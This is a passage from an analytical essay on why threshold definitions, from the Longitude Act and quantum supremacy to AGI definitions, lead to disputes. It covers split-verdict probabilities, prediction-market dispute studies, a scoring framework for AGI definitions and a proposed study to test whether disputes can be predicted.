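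The milestone had no official judge, and Science News' *Google claimed quantum supremacy in 2019* concluded that whether Google had reached it "depends on whom you ask". Other researchers later simulated the task on ordinary processors in hours. This weakened Google's claim, even though Sycamore's performance had not changed, because the definition compared Sycamore with the best ordinary method.

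### A code-breaking computer that nobody has seen

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing* (2022) defines a "cryptanalytically relevant quantum computer" as one large and sophisticated enough to break much of the public-key cryptography that digital systems use. No publicly known machine has met this definition.

This description is closer to the feared harm than quantum supremacy is, since Sycamore's calculation had no practical use, but it sets no time limit. If a machine needed eight months to break one key, a spy agency might consider a single valuable secret worth the wait, while a bank could stay safe by replacing its keys every month. Officials could therefore disagree about whether the machine was "relevant" even if they had its full specifications.

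They might not have the specifications, because a government that built such a machine would have good reason to hide it. The Congressional Research Service also notes a concern that states could steal encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have the machine. Waiting until one is confirmed to exist would therefore be a poor policy. The memorandum instead set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035, much as OpenAI and Microsoft later replaced AGI with dates.

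### What the drafters could have foreseen

| Rule | What a careful reader could have noticed at the time | What only later events showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longitude Act | A method can work once and still be hard to use. The Astronomer Royal would help judge rivals to astronomical methods. | The first solution would be a single watch with a secret mechanism. |
| Missile treaty | A laser in space could fall under two provisions. | A government would adopt the permissive reading 13 years later. |
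| Quantum supremacy | "Cannot" depends on the best ordinary method anyone has found. | IBM's estimate would be about 1.5 million times lower than Google's. |
| Code-breaking computer | "Much of" is vague, and there is no time limit. | Nothing yet |

In each of the three older cases, the weakness that caused the dispute was visible in the wording, but it is easier to spot in hindsight. The Longitude Act also required a method to give ships security within 80 miles of the shore, and "security" is at least as vague as "useful". A reader in 1714 might well have expected a dispute over that requirement, yet it plays no part in Gould's account of the dispute that followed.

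Drafters may also fail to foresee who will interpret their wording. *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) argues that Parliament never intended to create a standing board. Even a reader who saw that "practicable and useful" was a problem could not have known that a formal committee would interpret the phrase fifty years later.

### Rules that caused no trouble

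These cases are a biased sample, because people remember disputes and write about them. The Board of Longitude resolved to publish its minutes about Harrison to defend itself. A claim that everyone agreed to pay might have left few records. AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025) says that Harrison has dominated histories of the Board, although the Board existed for over a century and did much else.

Studying only the rules that caused disputes can be misleading. Suppose 100 rules contain a vague word and 10 of them cause disputes, while another 100 rules contain no vague word and two cause disputes. A vague word would appear in 10 of the 12 disputes, even though 90 of the 100 vague rules caused none. Someone who studied only the disputes might wrongly conclude that vague words usually cause trouble. To estimate the risk, or to run a statistical test across cases, researchers would have to collect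 rules without first knowing how they turned out.

Lesser-known cases could also be contentious. Gould describes how the watchmaker Thomas Mudge had to petition Parliament for his reward, and how rivals opposed a payment to another watchmaker, Thomas Earnshaw.

At least one claim the Board handled seems to have caused no serious dispute. From 1818 it administered rewards for ships that got close to the North Pole or part of the way through a north-west passage. The crews of HMS Hecla and HMS Griper received one of these, £5,000 for passing 110 degrees west in the Arctic in 1819. The rule concerned a place rather than an invention, so the Board could pay the crews without deciding whether other people could repeat the achievement. The nearest technological example is the Board's unanimous finding in 1765 that H4 was accurate enough, which it reached only after a second voyage, with the watch's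 rate declared in advance.

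## Can disagreement be predicted in advance?

A careful reader of the Longitude Act in 1714 could have listed its vague phrases but could not have known which one would cause a dispute. Resolution disputes about AGI, in which people disagree about how to apply one definition, are hard to predict for the same reason. Split verdicts, in which one definition is met and another is not, are easier to predict because their probability depends on forecasts that people already make and one that they usually don't.

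### The chance of a split verdict

Let *a* be the probability that some system meets definition A by a given date, and *b* the probability that some system meets definition B by then. The chance that systems have met exactly one of the definitions is

*P(exactly one) = a + b − 2P(both)*

The formula subtracts P(both) twice because *a* and *b* each include it. P(both) is at most the smaller of *a* and *b* and at least the larger of zero and *a + b − 1*. The chance of meeting exactly one definition therefore lies between *|a − b|* and the smaller of *a + b* and *2 − a − b*. If meeting B implies meeting A, that chance is *a − b*.

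Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.25.

| How the definitions are related | Chance of both | Chance of exactly one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting B implies meeting A | 25% | 35% |
| Statistically independent | 15% | 55% |
| Systems never meet both | 0% | 85% |

The last row is unrealistic for AI because progress towards one definition would have to prevent anyone from meeting the other. Better models and cheaper computing help with most definitions at once, so the chance is probably between 35% and 55%.

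This is the minimum chance that some system meets one definition but not the other. Even after systems have met both definitions, one system might meet only A and another only B.

The relationship between the definitions matters little if either one is nearly certain or nearly impossible to meet. With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.02, the chance that they disagree is between 58% and 62%, whatever the relationship. The relationship matters most when both probabilities are 50%, because the chance of disagreement can then be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

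For example, Gebele and Matthes (2026) point out in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* that Kalshi's contract on New York's temperature uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses one at LaGuardia Airport. Past readings from both stations would show how often only one of them passes 30 °C, which we couldn't work out just from knowing, say, that each has a 50% chance of doing so on a given day.

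AGI has no past readings, but forecasters could estimate the missing number, which is the chance that a system meets B if it meets A. If they put it at 40%, the chance of meeting both would be 24% and the chance of meeting exactly one would be 37%. The AI Impacts survey can't supply this number because it asked different people about HLMI and FAOL.

Market prices would be a poor substitute. Gebele and Matthes compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms and found that prices for equivalent contracts differed by 2% to 4% on average. They attribute the gaps to obstacles to trading, such as having to tie up money on two platforms until the contracts resolve, rather than to different beliefs. A small price gap between two AGI contracts would therefore not show that traders expected the contracts to resolve differently.

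### Six possible predictors of a resolution dispute

Past disputes suggest six things to look for in a threshold. The table applies them to Metaculus's question about the first general AI system and to New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Predictor | What to ask | Metaculus question | New York threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefined terms | Does an important word lack a definition? | "Reliably", "unified" | "Other material modifications" |
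| Discretion | How freely can the judge interpret the criteria? | Somewhat, as with a "sufficiently similar" demonstration | Very little, except on modifications |
| Optional test | Does the answer depend on a test nobody has to run? | Yes, a two-hour Turing test | No, developers can count operations |
| Letter and purpose | Could a system meet the wording but not the aim, or the reverse? | Yes, by passing four tests without being general | Yes, by being dangerous but cheap to train |
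| Stakes | What does someone gain or lose? | Forecasting scores | Penalties of up to $3 million |
| Who decides | Who gives the verdict, and do they have an interest in it? | Site administrators | A court |

*The Relativity of AGI* shows how many terms a short phrase can leave undefined. "Human-level" leaves open which humans to compare against, which tasks count, how to combine different abilities and what resources the system may use. Each could cause a separate dispute.

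Some predictors probably matter only in combination. A gap between a definition's wording and its purpose causes a dispute over resolution mainly when the judge has enough discretion to consider the purpose. For example, if a dangerous model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, New Yorkers might call their law badly designed, but they would agree that the model was below the law's threshold.

The chance of a dispute also depends on whether a system gets close to the threshold. If there is a 40% chance of that by 2030, and a 50% chance that people would then disagree, the chance of a dispute by 2030 is 20%. Whoever drafts the definition can influence only the chance that people disagree once a system is close.

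### Evidence from prediction markets

No published study seems to have tested whether the wording of AGI definitions predicts disputes about them, or whether independent scorers would rate the definitions the same way. The closest evidence comes from Polymarket.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 529,408 contracts, of which 1,634 (0.31%) had their results formally challenged. A statistical model used only information available when each contract was listed, such as its subject, wording and source. Given one challenged and one unchallenged contract, it rated the challenged one as riskier 78% of the time.

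The model was still poor at identifying individual disputes because they are so rare. Among the 5% of contracts it rated riskiest, only about 1.7% ended in a dispute. A high risk rating would be a bad reason to reject a contract, but it might justify spending another hour on the wording.

Dispute rates varied widely with the source of the answer. Only 0.08% of contracts that used an automatic price feed were disputed, compared with 1.01% of contracts with no identifiable source and 1.64% of contracts on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word.

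Mahrous and Di Pietro matched each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones that had the same topic, type of source and listing period, to separate drafting from subject matter. The odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each additional school grade of reading difficulty. They were 3.8 times as high for contracts with a clause about unusual cases, such as a postponed event, but among these contracts, those that covered more cases had fewer disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. If so, some writers already predict disputes with some success.

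The effect of stakes is harder to separate from the effect of wording. Disputed contracts made up 0.31% of the sample but 8.6% of its trading volume, perhaps because people are more willing to challenge a result when more money depends on it. But popular contracts may also be harder to settle. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (Adegbenro, 2026) found that among 269 listed contracts on African and Latin American events, those that were easier to settle attracted less money. Its proposed explanation is that platforms accept a contract that is hard to settle only if they expect a lot of interest in it. A contract on AGI would probably be both popular and hard to settle.

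Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, got a more discouraging result. They gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket contracts, half of them disputed, and asked which ones would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%; random guessing would give 50%. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from events outside the text, such as conflicting news reports.

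That conclusion seems too strong. Their models had seen only twelve examples, while Mahrous and Di Pietro's model learned from hundreds of thousands of contracts and also used information such as the type of source. But the result suggests that a drafter needs data on which kinds of rules have failed, as well as a careful reading of the rules.

### An existing scoring sheet for AGI definitions

Aguilera Briones published the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI) in June 2026. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

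- *Testability* (called operationalizability in the framework): could competent people agree on the result of a test?
- *Generality*: does the definition require breadth across different domains, without letting a developer choose the tasks afterwards?
- *Autonomy*: does it state whether the system must set its own goals?
- *Reference standard*: does it specify whom or what the system has to match?
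- *Stability*: does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate governance audit records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones gives no overall score, because a definition can be technically good and still leave the decision to an interested party.

| Position | Example scored | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
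| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task performance | A composite of common definitions | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability | DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
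| Learning efficiency | Chollet and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| No shared definition is possible | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Low | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

According to the audit of OpenAI's charter, OpenAI wrote the definition of AGI and could benefit from declaring AGI either early or late. The charter also names nobody to certify that AGI has been reached.

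Aguilera Briones selected and scored all six positions alone, and acknowledges that the framework has not been validated and that nobody has checked whether other scorers would agree. Some disagreement seems likely. Under the framework's rules, a definition gets only "partial" for testability if it leaves open something that could change the verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues let assessors choose the tests, and Chollet sets no pass mark, so "partial" looks like a better rating for both.

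The framework would also need changes before anyone could use it to predict disputes, because Aguilera Briones designed it to show whether a definition is suitable as a public standard. For example, defining AGI as beating the world chess champion would rate low on generality, but hardly anyone would dispute whether a program had met that definition. The framework also doesn't cover whether anyone has to run the test, which matters a great deal for Metaculus's AGI questions.

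### How to test whether disputes are predictable

A feasible study would start with thresholds set in past forecasting questions, prizes, contracts and laws. Researchers should draw them from complete lists, such as every technology question a site opened in a given year, rather than from famous disputes. One team would find 100 thresholds that caused disputes and match each with four undisputed ones on a similar subject and from about the same time.

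Coders who don't know the outcomes would then read the 500 texts as originally drafted and score each text from 0 to 2 on each of the six predictors. Two coders spending 15 minutes on each text would need 250 hours in total. Finding the disputes might take longer. If 8% of questions failed, as Bosse and colleagues estimate for annulments on Metaculus, researchers would need to search about 1,250 questions to find 100 failures. At Polymarket's dispute rate, they would need to search about 32,000 contracts.

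Annulments are only a rough measure of disputes, since some result from missing data. Researchers could also count questions on which independent judges disagree. In the set that Bosse and colleagues studied, three AI judges failed to agree on 131 of 1,499 questions, or about 9%.

The instructions to coders need care because "ambiguous" can mean two things. *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2010) distinguishes one reader's uncertainty about a text from disagreement among ordinary readers. A coder can be certain what "unified" means and still expect half of all readers to understand it differently. Expected disagreement is more relevant to disputes, so coders should estimate how many readers out of 100 would accept each reading.

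Adegbenro's study is a useful precedent. Two AI models scored 451 contracts and events on how easy they would be to settle, following written rules fixed beforehand. Their agreement on the two main scales was 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. On a third scale, which measured whether a trader could know the settlement date in advance, agreement with a human check was only 0.42 because the instructions could reasonably be read in two ways. It rose to 0.77 on a new sample after Adegbenro rewrote the instructions.

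AI coders would be risky in a study of old disputes because a model's training data may include the outcome. Human coders would be safer, provided they reported any text they recognised. Coders may also find some predictors much harder to score than others. When Caban and three AI raters coded 55 papers, they agreed well on whether a paper reported any suitable measure of agreement between judges. But their estimates of how many papers used an inappropriate or incomplete measure, or none, ranged from 61% to 84%. Coders will probably agree more often on whether a question names a source than on how far its wording is from its purpose.

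### What would count as failure

The researchers would measure how often the scores rank a disputed text above an undisputed one from the same matched group. Guessing would give 50%. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points with 100 groups, but about 14 with 20 groups, which is too wide to be much use.

The coders should also have to beat a simple baseline, a program that uses only a text's reading difficulty and whether it names a source. The researchers might require a gain of 10 percentage points, so if the program is right 65% of the time, the coders must be right at least 75% of the time. If the margin of error rules out a gain that large, the six predictors have failed, because human scoring adds too little to justify paying for it. If the margin includes both no gain and a 10-point gain, the study is inconclusive.

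Researchers need to set the margin that counts as success before they see the results. Adegbenro predicted that easily settled events would be more likely to get a contract, and found a difference of 10 percentage points in the expected direction. This was half the margin set in advance, so Adegbenro reported that the test had failed.

### Panels and hypothetical cases

In parallel, panels could classify hypothetical cases under each definition. *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) took a similar approach to testing the rules that courts use to interpret statutes. It asked 4,500 Americans and a sample of law students to judge hypothetical scenarios.

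For AGI, 100 judges per definition would give a margin of error of about 10 points. Each judge should apply only one definition, so that nobody adjusts one answer to fit another. Suppose three panels classify the same banned remote-work system, with these invented results.

| Definition | Judges who say the system qualifies | Chance that two judges disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 10% |
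| B | 8% | 15% |
| C | 52% | 50% |

Most judges accept the system under A and reject it under B, so A and B would give a split verdict. C would probably cause a resolution dispute. The same panels can therefore help predict both kinds of disagreement.

Researchers would first have to show that disagreement on a panel predicts real disputes. They could give panels some of the old thresholds, with hypothetical cases written by people who had seen only the original text. If the panels disagreed as much about thresholds that never caused a dispute as about those that did, their results for AGI would be of little use.

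The judges should also resemble the people who will make the real decision. Law students might suit a statute, but experienced forecasters would be better for a Metaculus question.

### Reasons to doubt that prediction will work

One objection is that there are very few AGI thresholds, and we may learn little about them from contracts on sport or cryptocurrency. Mahrous and Di Pietro's results give this some support. A related model, which predicted whether a contract would attract at least $1,000 in trading, ranked pairs of contracts correctly 94% of the time when tested on contracts from the same period as its training data. This fell to 58% on later contracts, most of which used forms of question that were absent from the training data. AGI definitions would also be unfamiliar to a model trained on ordinary contracts.

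The main patterns in disputes held up better when Mahrous and Di Pietro split the data by period, though all the data came from one platform. The proposed study could further check whether the patterns hold by setting the predictors' weights on forecasting questions and then testing them on laws and prizes. If the predictors failed there, nobody should rely on them for an AGI clause.

Hindsight is another problem, and hiding the outcomes from coders only partly solves it. The six predictors come from known disputes, such as those over longitude and missile defence, so those cases can't also test them. The best protection is to publish scores for current thresholds now and see whether disputes follow. For example, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and a prediction that its phrase "other material modifications" will cause a dispute over distilled models could turn out to be wrong.

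Future systems may also be unlike any case that a panel considers. Coders have an advantage here because they don't need to imagine the system. They could have expected trouble from the word "unified" without foreseeing a language model that writes its own game-playing program. Researchers could measure the problem by counting how many of the old disputes involved a feature from any of the hypothetical cases. If very few did, drafters should spend less time imagining future systems and more time choosing a good judge.

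Finally, some disputes may have little to do with wording. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis, which found that people who rule on disputed Polymarket bets have often placed bets on them. According to the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant, the newspaper also found that the ten largest voters cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. Contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price would rise over 15 minutes leave little to interpret, yet their dispute rate was 0.40%, slightly above average.

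Wording still seems to matter, since dispute rates vary so much with the source a contract uses. The proposed study could compare the two explanations by checking whether stakes and choice of judge alone predict disputes as well as all six predictors do. If they did, better definitions would prevent few disputes, and drafters should concentrate on finding a judge with no interest in the result.

A correct prediction could also look wrong, because a drafter who is warned about a clause may fix it and prevent the dispute. A forecasting site could allow for this by showing the risk scores to a randomly chosen half of its question writers. If the warnings cut the failure rate from 8% to 4%, the site would need about 550 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
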